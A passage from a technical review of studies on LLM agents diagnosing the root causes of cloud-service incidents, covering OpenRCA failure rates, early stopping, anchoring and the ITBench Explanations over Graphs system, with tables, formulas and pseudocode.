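| Fully correct | 7.5 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Misread what the data meant | 71.2 | 66.9 | 69.3 | 67.5 | 72.8 | 79.5 |
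| Incomplete exploration | 63.9 | 68.4 | 57.0 | 66.9 | 53.7 | 73.5 |
| Took a symptom as the cause | 39.9 | 40.0 | 45.4 | 45.1 | 34.9 | 34.2 |
| Did not cross-check | 18.6 | 11.9 | 12.8 | 19.1 | 13.4 | 35.4 |
| Wrote code that failed | 27.2 | 1.8 | 41.5 | 13.4 | 13.7 | 65.5 |

Only 4.1% of runs used up their steps. A few others crashed when they ran out of memory, but in the great majority the controller ended the run itself. A larger step limit would therefore have done little to prevent most of the failures.

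It is harder to say how many runs stopped too early. Kim and colleagues describe the 39.9% as cases in which the agent accepted the first anomaly it found without tracing it further. But their question is about the agent's answer, not its search, so an agent that inspected the true origin and wrongly ruled it out would also get a "yes". Incomplete exploration, where the agent skipped a relevant metric or component, is closer to premature termination as defined here. In many of these runs, the agent read only processor metrics, although the prompt also listed network metrics.

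The paper does not report which pitfalls occurred together, but the totals set a minimum. Since 71.2% of runs misread data and 63.9% explored incompletely, at least

$$71.2\% + 63.9\% - 100\% = 35.1\%$$

did both. In at least a third of all runs, then, a more complete search would have handed more data to an agent that was already misreading what it had.

### Does the shared program explain the errors?

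All five models misread data in at least two-thirds of runs and explored incompletely in more than half. Kim and colleagues infer from these similar rates that the main bottleneck is the program the models shared rather than any one model's limitations.

This inference is weak. The models also shared the tasks, the analyst that did the labelling and any weaknesses common to language models. Kim and colleagues link the misreading to a "common generative bias of LLMs", which would be a property of the models. Their data also include a counterexample. The executor's code failed to match the controller's instruction in 0.5% of steps with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.5% with GPT-5 mini. By the same logic, such a wide spread would suggest that the models caused these errors, yet a change to the program reduced them.

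The rate of mistaking symptoms for causes also doesn't explain which models did best. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate but the fewest correct diagnoses, while GPT-5 mini had the highest rate and came second in accuracy. Sonnet's runs had many other problems, including faulty code in two-thirds of them.

A better test would vary the program and the model separately. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, August 2026) did this with four newer models. It compared OpenRCA's agent with a general-purpose coding agent (Claude Code for the Claude model, OpenAI's Codex for the others) on the last 20% of incidents from each OpenRCA system, about 70 in all. The figures are percentages of fully correct diagnoses, averaged over the three systems.

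| Model | OpenRCA's agent | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.8 | 44.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.8 | 46.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 28.0 | 20.2 |

The general agent did clearly better than OpenRCA's agent with two models and worse with one, and with Sonnet the two agents differed by less than one incident. If the design of OpenRCA's agent were the main bottleneck for every model, replacing it should have helped all four. Replacing it did help all four on RCAEval, where OpenRCA's agent never exceeded 11.1%, so the design seems to work poorly on data it was not built for.

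*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) found that the program had a larger effect. The study pooled 90 incidents from eight sources and scored agents only on identifying the faulty component. Averaged over three models, a single ReAct loop that wrote its own database queries was right in 72.8% of incidents, compared with 43.3% for OpenRCA's agent. The model also mattered a lot, as OpenRCA's agent scored 32.2% with GPT-6 Luna and 63.3% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Only 14 of the 90 incidents came from OpenRCA, and the researchers did not test what caused the gap. One contributing factor is that the executor discards any output longer than 16,384 tokens after two attempts. GPT-6 Luna lost 16% of its executor steps this way.

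### How scores have changed

The accuracy figures from February 2026 are well out of date. In July 2026, Gopal and Krishnan ran OpenRCA's agent with GPT-5.2 in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* Their results for the three systems total 74 fully correct diagnoses out of 335. OpsHarness, built by Huang and colleagues, did much better, but it first learned from the earliest 80% of each system's incidents, with feedback on the right answers.

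| Date | Agent and model | Fully correct | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenRCA's agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% | All 335 |
| February 2026 | OpenRCA's agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.5% | All 335 |
| July 2026 | OpenRCA's agent, GPT-5.2 | 22.1% | All 335 |
| August 2026 | OpenRCA's agent, GLM-5.2 | 36.8% | Last 20% |
| August 2026 | OpsHarness, GPT-5.5 | 58.0% | Last 20% |

The first figure also led the official leaderboard, Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), in January 2025. An undated page from a third-party tracker, LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. Scores on the last 20% are not directly comparable with scores on all 335 incidents. The first three rows are comparable, and they show the same agent program nearly doubling its accuracy with a newer model. (OpenRCA 2.0, which a later section covers, is a separate set of incidents.)

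### Two prompts that did not help

Kim and colleagues also tested whether better instructions would fix the controller's reasoning. They tried two prompts on 70 tasks from the bank, using Claude Sonnet 4 because it had the lowest accuracy.

The first prompt required an explicit hypothesis for every category of metric, so the agent could not ignore memory or the network. The second described the common pitfalls and told the agent to avoid them, for example by not accepting the first anomaly as the root cause.

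With the first prompt, the agent formed hypotheses about memory use and other metrics it had previously ignored, but it misread the data about as often as before. With the second, it acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning and then made the same mistakes. Neither prompt meaningfully improved its diagnoses.

Huang and colleagues describe an incident that shows how this can happen. A coding agent investigating a delay in the telecom system found the right time window, then blamed the host whose network error count had jumped the most. That count was always erratic under heavy load. The true cause was an overloaded processor in another component, where the change was small in absolute terms but large compared with a normal level near zero. The agent needed to know what was normal for each metric, which a rule to consider every category would not have provided.

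Wider search can help only as far as the agent can interpret what it finds. Suppose an agent reaches the decisive data in half of its tasks and interprets them correctly one time in ten, so it solves 5% of the tasks. If a better prompt gets it to the data in 90% of tasks, it solves 9%, or about three more tasks out of 70.

The experiment was too small to detect a gain of that size. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 4.4% of all the bank tasks, which would be about three of the 70. Even if a new prompt kept all of these successes, it would need at least six more, tripling the accuracy, to reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The paper gives no accuracy figures for either prompt, so a modest improvement is still possible.

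The choice of model also makes the result hard to generalize. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote faulty code more often than any of the others, so it might never have properly tested a good hypothesis. Kim and colleagues conclude that the misreading is "a structural property of the generation process", but two prompts and one weak model cannot establish that. The experiment is even less informative about depth. The first prompt required breadth across metrics, and the second included only advice against stopping at the first anomaly. Neither required the agent to follow the causal chain to a set point or contained a full search algorithm like the one in the ITBench experiments.

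Newer models show a similar pattern on a larger set of incidents. In their October 2026 comparison, Bi and colleagues raised GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort from medium to the maximum. Its single-loop agent went from 31 to 54 tool actions per incident, but accuracy rose by only a few percentage points. Replacing Luna with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol reduced tool actions to 25 and raised accuracy by 14 points. Sol examined fewer components and made better use of the data it retrieved.

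### Richer communication between controller and executor

In the original design, the controller did not receive the executor's code, so it could not detect when the code carried out a different task from the one requested. It could also repeat a failed instruction because it had no information about the cause of the failure.

Kim and colleagues changed what the controller and executor exchanged. Along with its summary, the executor now returned its code and complete output, including error messages. It received the controller's full analysis, part of the previous output and the overall goal. The share of steps with a communication failure fell by about 14 percentage points with GPT-5 mini and about 15 with Claude Sonnet 4. The other two models tested improved less, and Gemini had made few such errors to begin with.

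The number of fully correct diagnoses rose from zero to two with GPT-5 mini, from one to three with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from two to three with Solar Pro 2. The reported percentages imply that each model attempted 41 bank tasks. Five extra successes in 123 attempts are encouraging but weak evidence. Gemini's baseline is also oddly low. It had solved 19.9% of all the bank tasks, and at that rate it would have solved about eight of these 41 instead of one. These tasks must have been unusually hard, or the setup differed in some other way.

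Runs also fell from an average of 11.9 steps to 9.2 and took 22.3% less time. Some of the original steps had evidently gone into fixing misunderstandings. Kim and colleagues do not report whether the agent mistook symptoms for causes less often after the change, so it is unclear whether the gain has any bearing on early stopping. A single loop that already sees its own code and errors would gain little from the same change.

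### Errors that more searching would not fix

In their main experiment, Gopal and Krishnan replaced OpenRCA's agent with their own system, in which a program does most of the searching for the model. The program extracts the unusual metric readings from the 30-minute window and passes them to GPT-5.2, which can still request logs and traces. In 69 of 70 incidents from the online market, the extracted readings included at least one from the faulty component, but the model got only 17.1% of the incidents fully right.

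To find out why, the researchers gave a second agent the true answer and asked it to build a chain of evidence for it. They compared this chain with the model's reasoning, separately for the component, the reason and the time. They called an error a reasoning gap if the evidence existed but the model reached the wrong conclusion, and data ambiguity if the agent could find no such evidence. Of 130 wrong items, 120 were reasoning gaps and 10 were data ambiguity. Two engineers labelled a sample of 30 items, and each agreed with the agent about as well as they agreed with each other.

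At least 8% of the errors in this experiment were therefore not caused by stopping early, because further searching would have found no decisive evidence. The true share is probably higher, because an agent that knows the answer can assemble a chain from evidence that would not have singled out that answer beforehand, and the method counts such cases as reasoning gaps.

Early stopping accounts for at most the remaining 92%. Some reasoning gaps involve evidence that the model never brought up, but others involve evidence that it had already considered. In one incident, the root cause was the shipping service, which was reading huge amounts of data from disk. The model listed this service as a suspect, with the correct start time, and noted its "very large fs reads" (fs means file system). It then dismissed the service and blamed the checkout service, whose trouble had started earlier.

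The prompt encouraged this mistake because its five-step procedure included a preference for the component whose trouble began first. Failures in this dataset have a median gap of 26.6 minutes, so a 30-minute window often opens with the lingering effects of the previous failure. When Gopal and Krishnan deleted the preference and tested the system on a second deployment of the market, fully correct diagnoses rose from 11 to 19 out of 78. They ran this test only once and did not check whether the increase was statistically significant.

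Adding rules about how to interpret this system's data to the prompt brought a larger gain. The researchers generated 158 such rules from the reports on the 70 incidents. One tells the model to diagnose a disk-reading overload when disk reads jump sharply, even if the processor also looks abnormal. On the second deployment, the rules raised the number of fully correct diagnoses from 11 to 28 out of 78, a statistically significant improvement. The number rose to 15 with rules that the same model wrote from only the names of the faults and metrics. The successful rules required 70 past incidents with known causes, but they show that a prompt can reduce misreading when it contains specific knowledge of the system instead of general warnings.

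## Six open models with and without a plan

On OpenRCA, an agent has to find abnormal readings in gigabytes of data and write working code before it can reason about causes, so a wrong answer may have little to do with its reasoning. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) at the University of Waterloo removed both tasks by giving six models a ready-made list of abnormal readings and a map of the system. They then compared three approaches: the tool-use loop, a plan made in advance, and a single answer without tools. The single answer matters most here because a model that replies only once has no search to end too early.

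### Three ways to use the same alerts

Conventional programs first turned the raw data into alerts. They flagged a metric when it moved more than three standard deviations from its mean, and a trace when its response time or status code was unusual. From the logs, they kept errors and rare messages. The researchers also built a graph of each system by hand, showing its services, databases and machines and the links between them. The model had to rank three suspected faults and give each one's location, type and the path along which it had spread.

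In all three workflows, the first prompt contained every alert.

- For the single answer, the prompt also contained the whole graph, and the model replied once.
- In the tool-use loop, the model looked up parts of the graph with six tools until it chose to answer. One tool listed a component's neighbors, and another listed every path between two components.
- With a plan, the model wrote a list of steps, carried them out with the same tools and revised the list as results came in.

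The 300 faults came from two applications. MicroSS supplied 152, with ten possible locations and five fault types. OpenRCA's online market supplied the other 148, with 56 locations and 15 types. The models, which anyone can download and run, ranged from 3 billion to 104 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1, did not support tool calls, so it gave only single answers. That left 16 combinations of model and workflow, which the team ran with four input formats, for 19,200 runs. Further runs, in which the team withheld the logs, metrics or traces, brought the total to 48,000.

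### Valid paths to the wrong cause

The table shows how often, in percent, the first-ranked suspect was right for the two models with the best overall results. A full diagnosis needs both the right location and the right fault type.

| System and model | Workflow | Location | Fault type | Valid path | Full diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroSS, Qwen 3 32B | Single answer | 36 | 42 | 15 | 31 |
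| | Loop | 35 | 41 | 11 | 29 |
| | Plan | 29 | 38 | 11 | 24 |
| MicroSS, Llama 3.3 70B | Single answer | 35 | 40 | 45 | 25 |
| | Loop | 36 | 42 | 62 | 27 |
| | Plan | 31 | 37 | 72 | 23 |
| MicroSS, random guess | | 10 | 20 | – | 2 |
| Market, Qwen 3 32B | Single answer | 7 | 8 | 18 | 1.9 |
| | Loop | 10 | 10 | 20 | 3.5 |
| | Plan | 9 | 8 | 23 | 2.4 |
| Market, Llama 3.3 70B | Single answer | 3 | 9 | 10 | 0.5 |
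| | Loop | 4 | 5 | 54 | 0.3 |
| | Plan | 2 | 5 | 54 | 0.2 |
| Market, random guess | | 2 | 7 | – | 0.1 |

A path is valid if every link in it exists in the graph, whether or not the fault spread that way. In the shop example, a path from the order service to the storefront is valid, even though the fault began in the inventory service.

On the market, Llama 3.3's valid paths rose from 10% with a single answer to 54% with the loop, while its full diagnoses went from about three in 592 runs to two. This can happen because a model that has already settled on a suspect can use a tool to find a path from that suspect to an alert, then copy the path into its answer. The path is real, but finding it does not test whether the suspect caused the alert.

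Paths did not improve in every case. On MicroSS, Command R+, the largest model, gave valid paths in 32% of single answers but only 17% of loop runs. The loop noticeably improved one diagnosis score, raising Qwen 3 32B from about 11 full diagnoses on the market to 21. Those 592 runs cover each of the 148 faults four times, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The plan never gave either model its best full-diagnosis score, and it took roughly twice as long as a single answer.

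### Small models and skipped exploration

The smallest models did much worse with a plan. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, put the right MicroSS location among its three suspects in 31% of single answers, 23% of loop runs and 5% of planned runs. Random guessing would achieve 30%. Most of its planned runs (77%) failed with an execution error, such as reaching the step limit or being unable to revise the plan. For Qwen 3 4B the figure was 87%. These runs broke down before the model could finish, so they are not cases of premature termination. (The ITBench experiments, covered next, include agents that abandon a plan.)

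Qwen 3 4B had a different problem in the loop, where it explored the graph in only 23.4% of its runs, compared with an average of about 94.5% for the other models. The task required a path made of real links, which the model could look up only with the tools, so most of its runs ended before it had the evidence it needed. On MicroSS, just 1% of its first-ranked paths were valid.

Its diagnoses were no worse, however. Qwen 3 4B gave a full diagnosis in 27% of MicroSS runs both with the loop and with a single answer. On the market, it found the location in 11% of loop runs, slightly more often than the much larger Qwen 3 32B. Stopping early harms a diagnosis only if the missing evidence would have changed it, and here the alerts in the prompt probably contained most of what the model could use, so looking up the graph would have added little.

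The surrounding program did not prevent this kind of early stop. According to *Grounded or Guessing?* (Riddell, 2026), a master's thesis on the same experiments, the program sent an error message to any agent that stopped without a final answer, but not to one that gave a complete answer without calling a tool.

### Sixteen reasoning failures

To find out what went wrong in the reasoning, the researchers read 30 runs and drew up a provisional list of failures. They refined the list over seven rounds. In each round, a person and a language model labelled 20 new runs. GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 runs, about 100 for each combination of dataset, model and workflow. The table gives the percentage of runs with each failure.

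| Failure | Single answer | Loop | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence for a claim | 85.3 | 85.1 | 69.8 |
| Unsupported causal link | 83.9 | 72.5 | 60.2 |
| Fabricated evidence | 51.8 | 44.1 | 45.1 |
| Blaming one copy of a service without specific evidence | 37.7 | 29.4 | 24.3 |
| Misreading a metric | 31.1 | 27.5 | 30.2 |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | 27.9 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| Cause placed after its effect | 26.3 | 22.6 | 15.8 |
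| Internal contradiction | 14.6 | 15.4 | 27.9 |
| Confused provenance | 13.5 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| Logical fallacy | 11.6 | 21.4 | 20.2 |
| Arithmetic error | 5.2 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Anchoring | 3.5 | 23.8 | 18.0 |
| Excessive speculation | 0.3 | 22.2 | 20.9 |
| Failure to update a belief | 0.1 | 4.7 | 12.7 |
| Repetition without progress | 0.0 | 25.3 | 25.9 |
| Treating an imagined tool result as real | 0.0 | 7.1 | 5.6 |

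Confused provenance is the closest match to settling on a symptom. It means blaming the component that reported a problem instead of the one that caused it. The example in the judge's instructions is blaming a web service for an error it logged "in a downstream service".

In this study, anchoring means fixing on one explanation early and neglecting others. The judge applied the label when a model considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives, or planned to check several components and did not follow through. Insufficient evidence means that a claim has some real support, but the support is too weak or too general. A model fails to update a belief when it keeps a claim that a later tool result contradicts.

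The increases in anchoring and in failure to update should not be attributed to the loop. The judge could mark anchoring only if the model could explore through tools or visible reasoning, and some models had neither when they gave a single answer. A model that replies once also has no occasion to update, because it receives no later result that could contradict it. The rates of confused provenance and insufficient evidence can be compared more fairly, and they are almost the same in the loop as in single answers.

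Two researchers checked the judge on 30 runs and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. This statistic measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0.92 is very high, but Riddell and colleagues do not specify whether it compares the two people with each other or with GPT-5. The sample is also too small to test the rarer labels. At the overall rate, 30 runs would include only one or two failures to update a belief.

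### Which failures go with wrong answers

Anchoring, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update a belief were the four failures most clearly linked to wrong answers. When the judge found one of them, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. This doesn't prove that anchoring caused the errors. Part of the link may reflect weaker models, since Llama 3.2 and Command R+ anchored more than the Qwen models and were also less accurate.

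Surprisingly, runs with confused provenance or insufficient evidence were correct slightly more often. This is probably an artifact of asking for three suspects. The judge marked a run if any of the three had the failure, while the scoring counted the run as correct if any of the three was right. In the shop, a model could correctly name the inventory service first, then add the order service to fill the list, and the run would be marked as both correct and a failure. We therefore cannot tell from the study how often blaming a symptom kept a model from the correct diagnosis.

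### Is the loop to blame?

The judge found confused provenance in 13.5% of the runs in which the model gave a single answer, even though the model had every alert and the whole graph before it wrote anything. The loop's step-by-step form, which Zhang and colleagues blamed for early stopping, therefore cannot be the only reason that models mistake symptoms for causes.

Early stopping may still be one of the reasons. Riddell and colleagues supplied all the alerts at the start, so the agent had little left to find and stopping early could do only limited harm. Similar error rates with and without a loop are therefore to be expected, and they don't show how much harm early stopping does when an agent has to retrieve its evidence piece by piece, as the one Zhang and colleagues studied did.

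The 13.5% figure is also rough. The judge stopped checking a suspect once it found fabricated evidence, which appeared in about half of the single answers, so it must have missed some cases of confused provenance. But the figure includes runs in which only the second or third suspect had the problem.

The simplified alerts weaken the argument somewhat. Each metric alert gave the time, the component, the metric and the direction of the change, but not its size or duration. In the earlier packet-loss incident, the diagnosis depended on comparing 48,213 milliseconds with 2 milliseconds. An alert reading "performance degradation" would have hidden that difference, and a model could reasonably have blamed the wrong component. Some of the confusion may therefore come from information missing from the alerts.

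A long list of alerts can also cause evidence dilution without a loop. When the researchers removed the trace alerts, full diagnoses usually became more accurate, by up to about six percentage points. They noticed that models concentrated on the calls recorded in traces and overlooked other links, such as which machine hosted a service. Removing the metrics, by contrast, typically cut location accuracy by 7 to 15 points.

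The models are old and fairly small, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what current systems can do. The argument about the loop holds up better, because the newer GPT-5.2 also made most of its errors in Gopal and Krishnan's experiment with readings from the faulty component already in front of it. (It could request more data, so this was not a pure single answer.)

### Anchoring in newer models

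An experiment on ten newer models suggests that searching does make anchoring worse. For *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) wrote short documents about fictional people and events, some supporting a right answer and some a wrong one. An agent could make three tool calls, each to search or open a document. Its first page of results always contained one document supporting each answer and one neutral document. The researchers changed only whether the right or wrong answer came first.

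When the document with the wrong answer came first, nine of the ten models chose that answer clearly more often. The increase was 26 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66 for MiniMax M2.5. When the models received all the relevant documents in full, without searching, the order had no detectable effect on nine of them.

The two conditions also differ in the evidence the model reads. In the example Xiao and Yu print, three documents support the right answer and two support the wrong one, so a model that reads all five sees a majority for the right answer. An agent that searches once and opens both documents has used its whole budget and has one source for each side. Order may have broken the tie, and some models declined to choose in most of their trials. A tie would also explain why the effect almost vanished when the models had all the evidence.

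The record of which documents the agents opened is more informative about early stopping. When the wrong answer was listed first, Claude Opus 5 did not open the document for the right answer in 142 of 200 trials, and it gave the wrong answer in 43% of those. It never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials when it opened that document. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the document but still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those trials. One more tool call might well have helped Opus 5, but Sol's problem was mostly how it weighed what it had read.

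Xiao and Yu also tested whether a long history keeps an agent pursuing an unproductive line of search. They gave agents a record of ten earlier search steps that either followed a dead end or covered irrelevant documents. The two records were almost the same length. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in every trial without a history, in 87% of trials with the irrelevant history, and in 23.5% with the dead-end history. The irrelevant history had no effect on the other eight models, but the dead-end history reduced switching in seven of them by 4 to 17 percentage points. At least over ten short steps, the content of the history affected switching more than its length did.

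An agent that settles on an explanation early is sometimes right. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran a ReAct agent ten times on each of 100 questions and compared the model's internal activity across runs. When this activity was similar at the fourth step, the runs tended to be similar in length, largely because they had retrieved similar evidence. But the similarity did not distinguish questions the agent usually got right from those on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. A monitor that detects when an agent has settled would therefore need a separate way to check whether the explanation is right.

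Making an agent look at opposing evidence does not guarantee a better answer either. In another of Xiao and Yu's tests, the user suggested a wrong answer. With an added instruction to search for evidence against its leading explanation, GLM-5 became 30 percentage points more accurate, though it opened opposing documents about as often as before. With the same instruction, MiniMax M2.5 opened them 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate.

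## ITBench: a program that decides where the model looks next

ITBench is an open-source collection of IT operations tasks from IBM. The agent receives a folder of recorded data and, unlike the models that Riddell and colleagues tested, has to find the evidence itself. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses 35 ITBench incidents to compare an ordinary tool-use loop with a system in which a program keeps track of what to examine next. With GPT-5.1, the ordinary loop found the origin of 4 incidents in most of its runs, while the new system did so for 31.

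The incidents come from applications that run on Kubernetes, software that starts, connects and restarts the parts of a cloud application. The incidents' causes include bad configuration, exhausted resources and failures that spread from one service to another. Each recording contains alerts, logs, metrics, traces, events such as restarts, and a history of configuration changes. The agent must list the components involved, mark those that caused the incident and describe how the fault spread. A second language model compares this answer with the answer key. Each system attempted every incident three times.

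The loop agent ran on Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent. It could run shell commands, write Python and use every diagnostic tool the researchers had built. Its prompt listed six phases, including building a causal chain, under a heading marked "DO NOT SKIP". The prompt also included a warning against jumping to conclusions and an instruction never to leave an alert unexplained. An agent that named a symptom and stopped was therefore breaking its instructions.

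### Where the loop loses the origin

To see how the loop went wrong, Jha and colleagues traced how far the true origin got in each run. A run could lose it at four points:

- *Never seen.* The dependency graph linked the origin to the symptom, but the agent did not follow the link.
- *Seen but not queried.* The origin's name appeared in a tool result, and the agent never asked for data about it.
- *Queried but not named.* The agent looked at the origin's data and did not call it a cause.
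- *Named but dropped.* The agent called it a cause during the run and left it out of the final answer.

According to the researchers, origins that the agent never saw were a substantial source of failure. They also checked the evidence for each origin and found that the agent often never fetched it, but rarely had it and ignored it. They conclude that "the bottleneck is discovery, not reasoning".

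When the agent never saw or never queried the origin, the run ended without the evidence it needed. This fits premature termination, although such runs were not necessarily short.

This conclusion seems to contradict the OpenRCA results, where GPT-5.2 usually had readings from the faulty component and still gave wrong answers. The kind of evidence may explain the difference. On OpenRCA, the decisive clue is often a number that an agent can interpret only if it knows the metric's normal range. An ITBench recording can contain the harmful change itself. In one incident from Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a later test built on the same data, the origin is a network rule called "frontend-block-all-ports". A model that reads that name has little left to interpret. Stopping early should do the most harm when the evidence is this easy to understand once the agent finds it.

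With both o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5, the agent abandoned its stated plan in more than half of cases. Jha and colleagues give three reasons: agents failed to update the plan, so some steps no longer applied; they lost track of earlier steps as the context grew; or they decided too soon that they had found the cause and skipped the rest. Only the last is premature termination, and the researchers do not count the three separately, so the rate of early stopping could be well below half.

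They also tested how the order of evidence affects an agent. They rearranged investigations so that the path from the symptom to the origin came first, without adding any information. Majority@k rose by 14% to 70%, depending on the model. They infer that an agent tends to keep an early wrong belief despite later evidence against it. This agrees with Xiao and Yu's finding that the order of search results could change an agent's answer.

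The researchers needed the answer key to choose the better order, so an agent could not use this method on a new incident. The order may also have hinted at the answer, since evidence that leads step by step to one component suggests that this component matters. The percentages are probably relative, like the other gains in the paper. If so, even the largest improvement would raise a model that solves 10% of incidents to only 17%.

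### Explanations over Graphs

The new system, Explanations over Graphs (EoG), divides the work between a model and a conventional program called the deterministic controller. The controller holds the dependency graph, keeps a list of components to visit, and ends the search. The model examines one component at a time and keeps no memory between visits.

Before the search begins, the model reviews the alerts, events and configuration changes, then chooses a time window and the first components to visit. Its prompt gives the highest priority to components whose configuration changed before the alerts and the lowest to alerting services with no associated change, which are likely symptoms, so the search can start close to the origin of the problem.

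For each visit, the controller assembles a packet with the component's logs, metrics, traces, events and configuration changes, a list of its immediate neighbors in the graph, and any messages from those neighbors. Everything else stays out of the context, which should limit evidence dilution. If a packet exceeds 80,000 tokens, the controller splits it into overlapping parts, which the model judges separately.

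The model gives the component one of four labels, along with the supporting evidence:

- *Healthy*: the component worked normally during the incident.
- *Symptom*: the component is in trouble, but the evidence points to a cause elsewhere.
- *Origin*: something in the component changed, such as its configuration, and the change explains the incident.
- *Defer*: the evidence is missing or inconclusive.

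In the shop example, the storefront and the order service would be symptoms. The inventory service would be the origin because someone cut its connection limit at 14:02. The order service could not be the origin, however many timeouts it logged, because nothing in it had changed. This test is useful, but it can miss a slow memory leak in code that nobody has touched for months, because there is no recent change to cite.

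The model also states which components caused the current one's trouble and suggests up to two more to visit. In outline, the search runs like this:

```
to_visit = components selected from alerts, events and changes
while to_visit is not empty and the visit budget remains:
    c = next component in to_visit
    packet = data about c + its neighbors + messages to c
    label, causes, suggestions = model(packet)
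    if the label of c has flipped too often:
        label = DEFER
    save the label; draw an arrow from each cause to c
    add unvisited causes and suggestions to to_visit
    if the finding about c has changed:
        send it to the neighbors of c
        add those neighbors to to_visit
answer = each ORIGIN that no other ORIGIN leads to
```

The messages let the system correct a mistake without starting again. When the finding about a component changes, EoG sends the new finding to the component's neighbors and puts them back on the list. Jha and colleagues call this semantic belief propagation, after a method for passing probabilities through a graph. EoG passes labels and short summaries of evidence instead.

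The search ends when the list is empty or the visit budget runs out. An empty list means no component needs a visit and no changed finding needs a response. Because two components could keep changing each other's labels, the controller fixes a label at "defer" after a set number of flips. It also visits each component at most five times by default.

In EoG, the model has no action that ends the investigation. When it finds a plausible explanation, which could end the run in an ordinary loop, it labels the component and the controller moves on to the next one. In the published pseudocode, even a component's first label counts as a change, so the controller visits its neighbors whether or not the model suggests visiting them.

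The answer can still be wrong when the list is empty. Jha and colleagues state three conditions for a correct result: the relevant data exist and the tools can retrieve them, the model judges each component correctly, and some path connects the alerts to the origin.

To choose the final answer, the controller uses the arrows, each of which runs from a cause to its effect. If $L_v$ is the label of component $v$, the selected set is

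$$\mathcal{F} = \{v : L_v = \text{Origin, and no other } u \text{ with } L_u = \text{Origin leads to } v\}.$$

If a configuration file and the service it broke are both labeled "origin", the controller keeps only the file, because an arrow runs from the file to the service. The controller can keep several independent causes. If it keeps none, the model makes its best guess from the evidence collected. EoG also adapts its route to the evidence, whereas RCLAgent, from Zhang and colleagues, assigns an agent to every span of a trace in advance.

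### A memory failure that is only an effect

Jha and colleagues explain the messages with an invented incident. A frontend calls a gateway, the gateway calls a processor, and the processor calls a database. The dependency graph lacks the link between the gateway and the processor. During a flash sale, traffic rises and each service amplifies the load, partly by retrying failed calls, until the database runs out of memory. The failure travels back to the gateway, users see error pages and an alert goes off. The investigation then runs as follows:

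1. At the gateway, traces show failed calls to the processor. The controller records the missing link, and the model labels the gateway a symptom.
2. At the processor, the logs show timeouts on calls to the database. The processor is a symptom too.
3. At the database, the log contains an out-of-memory error. The model labels the database the origin.
4. The controller returns to the database, this time with traffic figures in the packet. Requests from the processor are 30% above normal. The model changes the label to "symptom" and the processor receives a message.
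5. The processor's own traffic from the gateway is up 25%, and the gateway's traffic from the frontend is up 20%. The messages lead back along the chain.
6. At the frontend, the logs show the flash sale. The frontend becomes the only origin.

A search that ended after step 3 would have followed the calls to the end and found a real fault in the deepest failing service, supported by a log entry. Engineers would then restart the database, and its memory would fill up again.

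In the flash sale, extra load moves from the frontend to the database, while errors move from the database back toward the frontend. Steps 1 to 3 trace the errors to the database, where they began, but reaching the origin requires tracing the load back toward the frontend. In the shop, the fault began in the deepest service, so going deeper brought the agent closer to the origin. A depth requirement to find the deepest failing service would therefore work in the shop but fail in the flash sale.

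In one ITBench incident of this kind, a configuration change made a load generator, a program that imitates customers, send far more requests. The extra traffic overloaded the proxy through which requests enter the application, and its errors and delays rose. An agent that started at the proxy and searched the services behind it would be moving away from the load generator, where the problem began.

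The invented example may somewhat overstate how much the messages help. On the second visit to the database, the model received traffic figures that the first packet lacked, so a complete first packet might have prevented the mistake. The prompt also tells the model to suspect a traffic surge when a component runs out of resources without having changed. In the real system, the steps would come in a different order, because by default it visits at least two other components before returning to the same one.

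### Results by model

The main score, F1, combines precision $P$, the share of named causes that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of true causes that the agent named:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

An agent that names the one true cause and one wrong cause has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The table gives F1 in percent and the average number of tokens per run.

| Model | System | Pass@3 | Majority@3 | Input tokens | Output tokens |
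|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Loop | 22.9 | 8.6 | 779,000 | 9,300 |
| | EoG | 88.9 | 86.1 | 1,837,000 | 1,700 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Loop | 28.6 | 5.7 | 230,000 | 3,800 |
| | EoG | 84.1 | 79.4 | 1,751,000 | 2,100 |
| Kimi K2 | Loop | 48.6 | 28.6 | 1,021,000 | 8,800 |
| | EoG | 85.3 | 83.0 | 2,641,000 | 1,900 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Loop | 88.6 | 74.3 | 5,376,000 | 21,200 |
| | EoG | 94.5 | 92.1 | 3,390,000 | 2,000 |
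| MiniMax M2.1 | EoG | 72.9 | 64.2 | 1,881,000 | 2,100 |
| Mistral Large | EoG | 76.6 | 67.2 | 1,630,000 | 1,900 |

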